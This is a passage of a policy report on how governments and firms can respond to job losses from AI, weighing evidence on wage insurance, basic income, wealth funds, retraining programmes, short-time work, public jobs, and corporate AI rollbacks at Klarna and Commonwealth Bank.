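Eligibility for the subsidy raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four years. By then the eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidy, compared with average earnings of $68,630 among those just too young to qualify. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner, with the first spell without a job about three months shorter. The subsidy made lower-paid jobs more attractive and gave people a reason to search harder.

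The study found no sign that the subsidy pushed people into jobs with lower wages or less stable work, which critics had feared. The subsidy also did not help people change industry or move to another area, although its supporters had hoped it would.

Hyman and colleagues calculate that the programme paid for itself. A rough calculation for the worker in the example shows how that can happen. Returning to work 13 weeks sooner saves the state $5,200 if unemployment benefits are $400 a week. A 25 per cent tax on an extra $18,000 of earnings brings in another $4,500. The total of $9,700 is more than the $8,300 subsidy.

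Earlier schemes abroad did less well. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project covered 75 per cent of the gap for two years, for a random sample of displaced workers in five cities. Its effects were modest, and few people used it, partly because they had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. SRDC's *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* reports that in focus groups halfway through that period, participants were anxious to return to work but most had found the job market tough. The American scheme had no such deadline, and over 40 per cent of the eligible people who found work took longer than 26 weeks.

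Germany offered to cover half the gap between old and new pay in the first year and 30 per cent in the second for workers aged 50 or over, but they had to apply before starting the new job. When researchers told people about the scheme, more people knew about it but hardly any more used it, so estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to be useful. The Canadian and German results are therefore better evidence against deadlines and advance approval than against wage insurance itself.

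The American result may still not carry over to AI. The workers were around 50 and had less education than the average displaced worker, whereas many people in exposed occupations are graduates. The programme was also too small to affect the wider labour market. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that under a larger one, employers might offer lower wages, knowing that the state would make up part of the difference. And if 3 million people were looking for work and employers had only 1 million vacancies, a subsidy would change who got the jobs more than how many people worked. A subsidised 55-year-old might take a job that an unsubsidised graduate would have filled. Hyman and colleagues found similar effects in places with high and low unemployment, which is encouraging, but the country as a whole did not have a lasting shortage of jobs.

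Wage insurance is a good candidate for a moderate transition in which new jobs exist but pay less. The United States had a small program, but its authority lapsed for people who lost jobs after June 2022. Reviving it for AI alone would bring back the problem of proving what caused each job loss. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a mass layoff, falling employment in an occupation or a large drop in pay could instead serve as evidence of structural change. The economist Robert Litan, who has advocated this kind of insurance since the 1980s, has published costings for a wider scheme in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Any such scheme needs a rule for who counts as displaced, and one based on a fall in pay is the easiest to check from tax records.

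### If the jobs do not come back

Insurance works when a loss is temporary or affects few people. Dynan and colleagues describe a scenario in which losses are lasting and widespread. Over 30 years, AI raises productivity growth by 1 percentage point a year, unemployment rises by 2 points and labour force participation falls by 4. The economy ends up about 35 per cent larger than it would have been, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. People who keep their jobs gain only better public services, and those who lose them are poorer.

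Universal basic income is the best-known response. In its simplest form, the state pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year, slightly below the poverty line for someone living alone, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest, and more than 20 times the cost of the illustrative year of unemployment benefits.

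The gross cost of a flat payment is much higher than its net cost, because the government could recover much of the money through taxes. Someone earning $80,000 might receive $15,000 and pay $15,000 more in tax, leaving them no better or worse off. But the government would still have to raise tax rates, which can discourage work and investment. If it cut existing benefits to save money, poor families could lose out, because a flat payment would shift support towards childless adults and people on middle incomes.

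A guaranteed income for those without work would cost far less. Among about 275 million American adults, the scenario's changes in participation and unemployment would leave roughly 14 million more without jobs. Paying each of them $15,000 would cost about $210 billion a year. Officials would have to distinguish people who could not find a job from those who had retired or chosen not to work. The payment would also discourage work if it stopped as soon as someone found a job, because a person offered part-time work at $15,000 a year would gain nothing by accepting. If the payment instead fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the same person would be $7,500 better off, but more people would qualify and the cost would rise.

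Evidence on how much unconditional payments reduce work is mixed. Dynan and colleagues report that studies of existing schemes, including the annual dividend that Alaska pays residents from its oil fund, find modest to moderate effects. Critics reply that most of those payments were small or made long ago. If there are too few jobs, a government need not worry much about people who choose to work less. Unconditional payments can therefore be sensible when job losses are permanent but a mistake when they are temporary, which is a strong reason not to start them until the evidence shows which kind of loss is occurring.

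Income may also be a poor substitute for work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67 per cent thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. If machines did nearly all paid work, 39 per cent would prefer people to get their income from guaranteed public jobs and 31 per cent from a universal payment. In an experiment in a refugee camp, employment improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed would have worked for a time without pay. People in a camp have few other things to do, so the experiment is weak evidence about rich countries. The survey is a better guide to what voters might accept, although respondents were judging a future none of them has experienced.

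### Wealth funds and new taxes

A public wealth fund would buy shares in companies and use the returns to fund income support or pay citizens a dividend. Taxes on profits already give the state part of companies' income, but owning shares has some advantages. Companies can use accounting rules and foreign subsidiaries to reduce their tax, but they have a strong incentive to pay their shareholders. A later government could cut a tax rate more easily than it could give away a fund. People may also see a dividend as their own income rather than a handout.

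A public fund would take time to grow, however. If the government put in $60 billion a year, the amount that Third Way's taxes might raise, and earned 5 per cent after inflation, the fund would reach about $750 billion in ten years and $2 trillion in twenty. Paying out 4 per cent a year would then provide $30 billion a year after ten years and about $80 billion after twenty, a third of the illustrative cost of one year of unemployment benefits. An annual dividend of $15,000 for every American would require a fund of around $130 trillion, much more than the value of all listed American companies. A public fund can supplement other support, but it could not grow fast enough to pay for a basic income in response to job losses from AI.

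If the government borrows to buy shares, it comes out ahead only if they earn more than the interest on its debt. One proposal would instead have generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares, but officials would first have to define an AI company. Much of the gain may come while companies are still private, before ordinary investors can buy shares. A fund could invest at that stage, but it would risk conspicuous losses, and politicians might choose which firms to favour. Individual accounts would give people more control but would let them make bad investments.

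Taxes can raise money sooner. In the scenario above, Dynan and colleagues estimate that the federal government would collect about 15 per cent of the extra income going to capital. The rate would be about 26 per cent if the same rich households earned that income from a mixture of work and capital. After 30 years, faster growth would reduce federal debt by 49 per cent of GDP in the first case and by 94 per cent in the second. Under present tax rules, a shift of income from work to capital would therefore roughly halve the fiscal benefit of AI.

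The simplest way to pay for income support is to raise existing taxes on capital gains, inheritances and company profits. Officials already know how to collect these, but higher rates reduce the return on saving and investment, and companies can move profits abroad. A wealth tax would reach people whose fortunes grow without producing taxable income, but officials would have to value private assets, and a federal wealth tax in the United States might be unconstitutional. Some economists prefer taxes on consumption, which would also collect money when shareholders spend gains they made before the tax began. The unemployed would pay such a tax too, unless basic spending were exempt.

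A tax on AI use, or on the computing power behind it, would raise money from the technology. It appeals most to countries that import AI. In the earlier British example, a firm replaced an employee who cost 100 with an American service that cost 40, and tax revenue fell from 30 to 15. A 25 per cent tax on the service would bring in 10. If the firm bore the whole tax, its profit would fall from 60 to 50 and the tax on that profit from 15 to 12.5. Total revenue would be 22.5, so the state would recover half the loss without having to tax the supplier's profits in America.

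A tax on AI use would also apply to a hospital that uses AI to catch more cancers without cutting any jobs. It would raise the cost of tools that help workers as well as tools that replace them, and firms could move some AI work to countries without the tax. It is a reasonable source of money for a government that also wants to slow AI adoption. A government that wants the productivity gains would do less damage by taxing the resulting profits and income, if it can collect those taxes.

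All these measures are hard to time. If the government waits until a few owners hold most of the gains, those owners will have more political power to resist new taxes, but if it acts now, it may tax investment to pay for a disaster that never happens. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small, with a modernised form of trade assistance and modest purchases of shares, or passing a law that would start the purchases if capital's share of national income rose above a set level. A small fund would let officials practise managing shares and agree on who controls the votes that come with them, which is easier before the fund is worth trillions of dollars.

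## Moving workers into other jobs, and slowing job losses

Income support gives displaced workers time to look for another job, and most official plans, including the British and American ones, rely on retraining to help them find one. Researchers have evaluated retraining for decades, often by comparing people randomly offered a place on a course with those who were not. The results depend heavily on the type of course and on whether employers are hiring.

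### General retraining programmes

The main American scheme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. Local offices help people look for work and pay for some of them to train. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) covers 23 million records from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5 per cent of participants received any training. Among people with a recorded job both before and after taking part, 27 per cent returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry.

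Jacobs and Canedy also gave participants a score between −1 and 1, based half on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involves less routine work. The average was 0.05, barely better than no change, and this overstates the scheme's results because the score leaves out people who dropped out or found no job. The score also counts a move into less routine work as progress, although AI can do much non-routine office work. A warehouse worker who became a junior copywriter could score well and be more exposed to AI than before.

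These records cannot show what would have happened without the scheme. According to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025), a randomised trial of an earlier programme, between 1987 and 1992, found no significant improvement in employment or earnings. A trial of its successor found that one-to-one counselling raised employment and earnings, but that training had no positive effect within 30 months, which is a short time to judge courses that can last a year or more. *Further Education During Unemployment* (Leung and Pei, 2023) followed unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college. They earned less than similar people at first, but about 6 per cent more three to four years after enrolling.

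A lack of money and information is part of the problem. Each year WIOA gives about 200,000 people training vouchers worth $500 million in total, or about $2,500 each. They must choose among more than 75,000 courses without comparable data on results. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that about 40 per cent of participants go into low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant. Apprentices did best in their study, but apprenticeships made up only 2 per cent of WIOA training in 2023–24. Employers choose their apprentices, so some apprentices would probably have done well without the training.

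### Short courses tied to employers

Some short courses designed with employers have done much better. Per Scholas, a non-profit that began in the Bronx, teaches computer support in 15 weeks. Its staff select applicants who can probably finish the course but would struggle to find such a job without it. Local employers help shape the curriculum, and staff help graduates find work. WorkAdvance, a randomised trial at four organisations, added coaching after people started their new jobs.

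| Programme | Training | Effect on yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, first trial | Computer support | 32% higher in year 2 |
| Per Scholas in WorkAdvance | Computer support, with later coaching | 14% higher in year 7, 15% in year 8, no clear gain in years 9 and 10 |
| Three other WorkAdvance sites | Environmental work, transport, manufacturing, health care | No significant average gain in year 7 |
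| Year Up | One year in IT or finance, for ages 18 to 24 | 30% higher in year 7 |

The Per Scholas figures come from *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that paid for the trial's long-term follow-up. Over ten years, the people offered a place in WorkAdvance earned about $42,000 more than the control group. The course costs about $8,000 in 2025 prices. The results for the other sites come from MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*, and those for Year Up come from another Arnold Ventures summary.

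*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials of sectoral employment programmes and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. In WorkAdvance, the gains came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations. They did not come from a lasting rise in employment, since the effect on employment at Per Scholas, one of the WorkAdvance providers, had disappeared by the fifth year. Courses like these could help a displaced office worker avoid a large pay cut, but if there were too few jobs, the courses would mainly change who got them.

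Expanding the model quickly would be difficult. Per Scholas was the most experienced of the four WorkAdvance providers, and two of the others were new to this kind of training. In a crisis, a government could fund thousands of such courses but could not quickly create enough providers that local employers trust. Per Scholas's trial participants also had low incomes and were 31 years old on average, so their results are weak evidence of how a dismissed lawyer of 50 would fare.

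### When AI may reach the new job too

The best evidence for retraining comes from programs that prepared people for work now exposed to AI. Per Scholas trained people for jobs such as help desk technician, and Year Up for office jobs in IT and finance. AI now answers many of the questions that people used to take to a help desk. Someone who starts a course like these today could finish it after employers have stopped hiring for the job.

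This risk matters most for long courses. Suppose a short course costs $8,000 and raises pay by $5,000 a year, roughly the figures for Per Scholas. A two-year course costs $85,000, including lost wages, and raises pay by $15,000 a year. If the gains last ten years, they total $50,000 and $150,000, so both courses are worthwhile. But if each year there is a 20 per cent chance that AI permanently removes the new occupation's pay advantage, the short course still brings in about $22,000 on average. The long one brings in about $43,000, half its cost, partly because there is a 36 per cent chance that the advantage disappears before the student graduates.

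So far, exposed workers who train have benefited. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who trained under WIOA with similar people who received only job-search help. Trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,000 more per quarter before 2020 and $3,000 more by 2022–24, mainly because they moved into less exposed work. These results look better than Jacobs and Canedy's because they cover only the small minority who trained, and trainees may have been more motivated than the comparison group.

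The first version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), found that AI-exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29 per cent less than those who took more general training. The gains came mostly from the years when employers were most short-staffed. In a failed transition employers would have plenty of applicants, so planners should expect smaller gains. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common exposed trainees, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), so the study is weak evidence about highly paid professionals.

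Retraining can build on what displaced workers already know. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues against retraining them as software engineers. A former paralegal who understands contracts can learn to spot clauses that an AI system has invented, and a former financial analyst can check a valuation for circular assumptions. Such training is shorter and uses more of their experience, but its value depends on AI continuing to need human checking. Training for physical and personal work, such as electrical repair or care, avoids much of that risk, though these jobs often pay less. A government could offer both kinds of training and stop paying for new places on a course when hiring in the target occupation falls.

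### Job-search help and the Danish system

Helping people look for work costs less than training them and works sooner. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes from many countries and found that job-search help has small effects that appear quickly, while training has almost no effect in the first year and larger effects after two or three. In Nevada in 2009, officials called benefit claimants in for an eligibility check and gave them job-search help at the same appointment. These claimants spent about three weeks less on benefits than a randomly chosen comparison group.

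Denmark has gone furthest with this approach. It has spent close to 2 per cent of its national income on training, job-search help and similar programmes, compared with about 0.1 per cent in the United States. In the winter of 2005–06, officials in two Danish counties randomly assigned half of newly unemployed people to an intensive programme. They took a job-search course a few weeks into unemployment, then met frequently with a caseworker. They found jobs about 30 per cent faster than the other half, and their median spell of unemployment was 11.5 weeks rather than 14.

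Pieter Gautier and colleagues later compared the two counties with the rest of Denmark. People in those counties who were not on the programme found work more slowly after it began, so some of the participants' gains came at the expense of other job seekers. The economists concluded that a nationwide version could leave Denmark worse off, although an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would have recommended it. In a French trial with unemployed graduates, job-search help also harmed others looking for work, mostly where jobs were scarce, and the benefits faded within a year.

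The Danish system is therefore good at matching people with existing vacancies. It would help most if jobs were available but hard to find, and would do little if vacancies ran out. Longer retraining has also worked well in Denmark. Anders Humlum, Jakob Munch and Pernille Plato found that workers who took degrees after a physical injury earned 25 per cent more than before the accident. But these workers moved from manual to office work, while many people displaced by AI would have to move the other way.

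### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The closest precedent for a scheme reserved for workers displaced by AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It offered far more than ordinary unemployment insurance, including training, wage insurance for older workers, help with health insurance and grants for moving. A person in training could receive income support for up to 130 weeks.

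Workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Two workers, a union, the employer or a state official filed a petition for a group, and the Labor Department investigated whether trade had "contributed importantly" to the job losses. Investigators typically had to establish that the firm's sales or output had fallen, that competing imports had risen, and that those imports had contributed to both the fall and the layoffs. If the department certified the group, state officials got a list of the workers and wrote to each one, who then applied individually.

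The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers Program* (2022) reports that in the 2021 financial year the department took a median of 83 days to decide a petition, and 153 days when it rejected one. The department certified 801 groups with about 107,000 workers and rejected 217. The programme served only 21,286 people that year, including some from groups certified earlier. About half of the people served were in training, but only 180 trained on the job and seven were apprentices. Some certified workers never lost their jobs, so the number certified overstates how many needed help. But a large evaluation found that even under earlier rules only about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit.

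That evaluation, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), compared participants with similar people on unemployment insurance. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned either about the same as the comparison group or $3,300 less, depending on how the two were compared. The programme cost society more than it returned, unless it made trade deals easier to pass. However, many participants finished their courses during the recession that began in 2007, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it.

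*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses records of 300,000 workers whose petitions the department assigned more or less at random to its investigators. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so similar workers had different chances of getting help. Those who received it gave up about $10,000 of income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who did not. In areas with high unemployment, they were also more likely to move away and change industry. By the tenth year, their annual earnings were no higher than those of the others, probably because their new skills had gone out of date.

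Hyman's study is better evidence on whether TAA helped, because random differences between investigators allow a fairer comparison than matching people on recorded characteristics. But the support cost about $50,000 per person, roughly as much as the workers gained, and Hyman estimated an annual return of 0 to 9 per cent. If AI makes skills obsolete faster than trade did, the return would be lower.

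TAA lasted only as long as Congress kept renewing it, usually alongside new trade legislation. The last renewal, in 2015, included an end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). In July 2021 the rules tightened automatically, so service workers could no longer qualify and the cap on training money fell from $450 million to $220 million. On 1 July 2022 the Department of Labor had to stop certifying new groups. The House of Representatives had twice passed bills that included an extension, but neither extension became law.

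Workers in groups the department had already approved lost their right to help if they still had their jobs on the end date. They included 1,925 workers at the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). By March 2025 the department held petitions it had no power to investigate, covering 192,296 workers. It closed its online petition system that May and still cannot accept new petitions, according to a department notice.

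### Lessons for a scheme for workers displaced by AI

Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder than proving that trade did. Customs officials record imports, so investigators could check whether competing goods had entered the country. No agency records the tasks that AI takes over, and employers have little reason to report them. *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, from the American think tank Searchlight, warns against repeating TAA's narrow rules and favours expanding programmes that serve all displaced workers.

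Governments could also remove the need to apply. On the labour law blog OnLabor, the Harvard law student Andrew Dunn proposes that workers covered by a layoff notice be enrolled automatically in benefits like TAA's. That would avoid the months of waiting and reach people who never open the letter. It would miss small layoffs and graduates who were never hired, so individuals would also need other ways to qualify, such as after a period without work or a large fall in pay.

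It would also be useful to help workers retrain before they are laid off, because they give up less income while still employed. In 2021, only 76 TAA participants trained before their layoff. A scheme for AI should not have a fixed end date, since Congress could let it expire just as displacement began. A law that kept the scheme open but reduced its spending when few people needed it would be safer.

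### Cutting hours instead of jobs

Retraining and job-search help cannot place people faster than employers create vacancies. Governments can also try to slow job losses, to give new jobs more time to appear. Short-time work is the best-tested method. When demand falls, a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of its staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Under Germany's scheme, Kurzarbeit, a worker with a net monthly wage of €2,000 whose hours fall by 40 per cent loses €800. The state pays 60 per cent of that loss (67 per cent for parents), so a worker without children receives €1,680 in total.

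About 1.5 million Germans were on Kurzarbeit at its peak in 2009. German output fell by about 5 per cent that year, yet unemployment hardly rose. The scheme was only part of the reason. OECD economists estimated that it had saved about 235,000 jobs by the autumn of 2009, but German firms had also hired cautiously before the crisis, and many let staff use up overtime they had built up in earlier years. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) therefore gives Kurzarbeit too much credit for making Germany the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the crisis.

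The subsidy also paid for hours that firms would have cut without dismissing anyone. If the 1.5 million workers lost about a third of their hours on average, the state was supporting the equivalent of 500,000 full-time jobs but saved fewer than half that many. The economist Almut Balleer and colleagues found that Kurzarbeit's permanent rules, which let firms claim as soon as their orders fell, saved jobs at low cost, while the extra measures politicians added during the crisis had no detectable effect. This is good evidence for setting up such schemes in advance.

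Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's short-time work subsidy preserved jobs during the recession, but that low-productivity firms used it most. When the subsidy ended, the jobs it had protected disappeared. Meanwhile, healthier firms nearby grew more slowly because workers they might have hired stayed where they were. In a long transition, this harm would grow every year.

Short-time work suits a temporary fall in demand, but a firm that has automated its accounts department will not need those hours again. The scheme could still help a firm that does not yet know whether its AI system works. An insurer could put its claims team on 60 per cent of their usual hours for six months instead of dismissing them. If the system failed on difficult cases, the insurer would still have its experienced staff. If it worked, the staff would have had six months to train or look for another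 job. A strict time limit would keep the state from paying for jobs that were no longer needed.

### Credits for keeping staff, and notice of layoffs

Most of the money from a tax credit for keeping staff tends to go to firms that had no plans to dismiss anyone. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees intends to dismiss 50. The government offers $5,000 for each employee the firm keeps, and the firm decides to keep 20 of the 50. It then claims $4.85 million for its 970 employees, so the government pays about $240,000 for each job saved.

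The United States had a similar experience during the pandemic. The Paycheck Protection Program lent businesses about $800 billion and forgave the loans of those that kept paying staff. David Autor and colleagues estimated that it cost $170,000 to $257,000 to preserve one job for a year, and that only 23 to 34 per cent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The Employee Retention Credit, a tax break, attracted so many doubtful claims that the tax authority stopped processing new claims in September 2023.

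Limiting the credit to redeployment would waste less money. A firm could receive it only for an employee who moved from a job the firm had closed to a different one, and only if the employee was still there a year later. Firms might relabel jobs to qualify, so officials would have to check that the duties had changed. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) suggests larger tax credits for firms that retrain the people they lay off. This could help workers whose employer has no other job for them, but the firm has little reason to choose a good course for someone who is leaving.

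Notice and consultation rules cost the state almost nothing. American law requires 60 days' notice of a large layoff, and New York requires 90. European Union law goes further by requiring employers to consult workers' representatives on ways to avoid large layoffs or cut fewer jobs. In Germany, employee-elected works councils can also negotiate compensation. Notice lets people look for a new job while they still have an income. Swedish research found that workers with a right to longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs, though they were less productive in their last months at the old job.

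Dunn goes further and proposes that states require businesses to assess how AI would affect workers, and plan how to reduce the harm, before introducing it. An assessment could prompt a firm to consider redeploying workers while it still could. But nearly every firm now uses AI in some form, and officials would struggle to review all their assessments. A rule limited to large employers that plan to cut a whole department would be easier to enforce.

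All these measures protect people who already have jobs, but AI has so far mainly reduced hiring. Even if the law banned all layoffs, firms could shrink by not replacing people who leave, and the harm would fall entirely on young applicants. Any rule that makes dismissal harder should therefore come with support for entry-level hiring, such as a subsidy for a person's first job.

### The economic case for gradual automation

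Economists have usually advised governments to let automation proceed and compensate those who lose out. *Inefficient Automation*, by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, gives a reason to slow automation even if a government cares only about efficiency. A firm automates when its future savings outweigh the cost today. Displaced workers lose income now and cannot easily borrow against better-paid work later, so the loss hurts them more than the firm takes into account.

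Suppose automation costs a worker $30,000 this year and raises the economy's income by $40,000 in five years. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, the future gain is worth about $34,500 today, so the investment appears worthwhile. But a worker with no savings may have to sell a car or miss rent payments, and might need $60,000 in five years to make up for losing $30,000 now. In that case, even receiving the entire gain would leave the worker worse off. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the best policy slows automation considerably and raises welfare by about 4 per cent. Slowing automation helps even when benefits are generous.

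Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Gradualism* by looking at how long people take to change jobs. Sudden automation harms workers who cannot move quickly. If it happens slowly, older workers can retire and younger ones can choose other occupations. Lehr and Restrepo calculate temporary taxes on new technology that start high and fall over time. The taxes delay automation without preventing it, and the revenue could support displaced workers in the meantime.

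In both models, the government can identify automation and tax it, but in practice a firm may use the same AI software to help one employee and replace another. A more practical first step would be to end tax rules that favour machines over people. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 per cent but equipment and software at about 5 per cent. Bringing the two rates closer would discourage automation that barely saves money and have little effect on the most productive uses.

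The main objection to slowing automation is that anyone who does it alone loses business. Suppose two insurers charge $500 for the same policy, $100 of which pays for staff. If one automates and cuts its staff cost to $60 and its price to $460, customers leave the other, whose staff lose their jobs anyway. Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo found a similar pattern in French data on industrial robots. Firms that adopted robots hired more people, but their competitors lost so many jobs that total employment in the industry fell. A firm that wants to protect its workers may therefore have to automate, even though firms as a group would employ more people if none did.

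A national rule solves this problem between domestic firms, but not between countries. If Britain slowed automation in insurance while other countries did not, foreign insurers could win its customers, and Britain would lose both the jobs and the tax on the profits. The danger is smaller where customers cannot easily buy from abroad, as in schools, hospitals, courts and local shops. It is also smaller in a large market, because a government can apply its rule to foreign firms that sell there. A country could therefore slow automation in its public services on its own, although those services would be more expensive. It would need partners to do the same in finance or software.

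Limiting the pace of automation also delays cheaper goods and better services, so it makes sense only when jobs are disappearing faster than people can find new ones. It would work best as a temporary measure with set conditions for starting and ending. If it had no end date, firms with little to gain from competition would press to keep it.

### Public jobs as a fallback

If there are still too few vacancies, a government can hire people itself. The United States did this during the Great Depression, when the Works Progress Administration employed about 8.5 million people between 1935 and 1943, many of them building roads and schools. Modern evaluations usually measure whether people in public jobs later find ordinary ones, and Card, Kluve and Weber found that the schemes had little or no effect on this. But where there are no ordinary jobs to find, comparing a public job with a year on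 benefits is fairer.

In 2020 the public employment service began offering a job to every resident of the Austrian village of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for a year. Some made furniture, renovated buildings or looked after public spaces, and others got subsidised jobs with private firms. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner compared participants who started early with those who started later, and the village with similar places. Participants' income, financial security, social contact and sense of status improved, and long-term unemployment in the village almost disappeared. The scheme cost about €30,000 a year per participant, roughly what the employment service estimated that a year of unemployment cost the state. However, it had only about a hundred participants, and most had little chance of getting an ordinary job.

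India runs a much larger scheme, which entitles each rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year. When the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced a more reliable payment system in randomly chosen areas, poor households' earnings rose by about 13 per cent. Most of the increase came from private work, because employers had to pay more to compete with the scheme. The result suggests that public jobs need not shrink private employment, though a rural labour market in which a few landowners set wages differs greatly from a city with many unemployed accountants.

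Public jobs can also replace existing ones. In the 1970s some American cities used federal job-creation money to pay staff they would have employed anyway. A government could reduce this by funding only posts above each employer's previous staffing level, but councils facing falling tax revenue would be tempted to let ordinary posts lapse first. Part-time schemes can also provide less work than their headcounts suggest. South Korea's programme employed about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021, according to AI Frontiers, but many of them worked only about 30 hours a month.

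Suppose the United States paid people $45,000 a year and spent another 25 per cent on supervision, equipment and payroll taxes. A million jobs would cost about $56 billion a year. If those people would otherwise have received $450 a week in benefits, the extra cost would be about $33 billion, less the tax they paid on their wages. Five million jobs would cost about $280 billion in total, more than the illustrative $240 billion for a year of unemployment insurance, but the country would also get the work those people did.

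The sectors usually suggested for displaced workers are care, education and infrastructure, which differ in how quickly they can take people on. Someone can learn to assist in a care home or a classroom within weeks, but a nurse or teacher needs years of training. Infrastructure projects need skilled workers, planning permission and machinery, so they create few jobs in the first year unless the plans are ready. Many displaced office workers could do administrative work in overstretched courts or benefit offices, but the government may be automating that work too.

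A government could prepare by keeping a list of useful jobs that hospitals, schools and councils could fill within three months, with a supervisor named for each. It would also have to set the pay in advance. Pay well above the local rate would draw people from private jobs that still need doing, and pay below it would undercut existing care workers. As in the Austrian village, the offer could start after a year without work, which would give most people time to look for an ordinary job first.

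## How firms can plan for AI adoption that goes wrong

Benefits, retraining and public jobs help people after an employer has cut their work. The employer can prevent some of the harm earlier, because the damage from a disappointing AI system depends mostly on what the firm gave up to install it. A bad system is expensive and inconvenient even if the old staff are still there, but once they have left, the firm may have no other way to do the work.

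### What goes wrong

AI adoption often starts to go wrong in the budget. A firm that expects a new AI system to do the work of 50 people may take their salaries out of next year's budget before the system has handled a real case. If the system falls short, there is no money to keep the 50, and a manager who asks for it must admit that the promised savings were wrong. Many AI projects do fall short. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives reported by Fortune (2025), only one in four had delivered the return it promised. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study by the research firm Gartner in which 80 per cent of companies had cut staff, but the cuts were not linked to higher returns. A project can miss its target and still be useful, so neither figure is a failure rate.

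An AI system's overall error rate can hide costly errors in unusual cases. Suppose a bank settles 100,000 customer disputes a year, 10,000 of them difficult. Its staff get 1,800 routine disputes and 1,100 difficult ones wrong. An AI system also gets 2,900 wrong, but 900 are routine and 2,000 are difficult. If a routine error costs the bank $50 and a difficult one $2,000, the staff's errors cost about $2.3 million a year and the AI's about $4 million.

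Some kinds of case are too rare to turn up in an ordinary trial. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gets fewer than 1 in 100 cases of a given kind wrong, testers need to see it handle about 300 of them without an error. If one dispute in a thousand were of that kind, the bank would need three years to see 300. Testers therefore have to collect old cases of that kind and run them through the system.

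A firm that has replaced its staff with AI depends on its AI supplier far more than it did when it signed the contract. If the AI costs $1 million a year and the staff cost $6 million, the supplier can charge several times as much before rebuilding the team becomes cheaper. It can also withdraw a model or change a model's behavior, and an outage stops all the work at once. Buying from two suppliers helps only if their products run on different underlying models.

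The people who leave may also be the only ones who could have noticed the system failing. Experienced staff know which customers' complaints signal a wider fault and which rules have exceptions, and few firms write this down. Without these staff, a firm may first learn of a failure from customers or a regulator.

### Reversals at Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known case. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Klarna had let its workforce shrink from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and it hoped to reach 2,000, according to Finextra. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski admitted that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began testing remote human agents who log in when they want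 to work, and hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents it used through contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

Klarna's reversal was smaller than many headlines suggested. It restored customers' access to a person but kept automating the simpler questions. Klarna told Fortune that it was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer service agents, and that it remained "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski clarified the remarks within weeks, as March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. By early 2026 its AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

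Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed AI-related job cuts before the affected staff had left. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because an AI voice bot would take customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff reported rising workloads, and the union took the case to a workplace tribunal, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The union said that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

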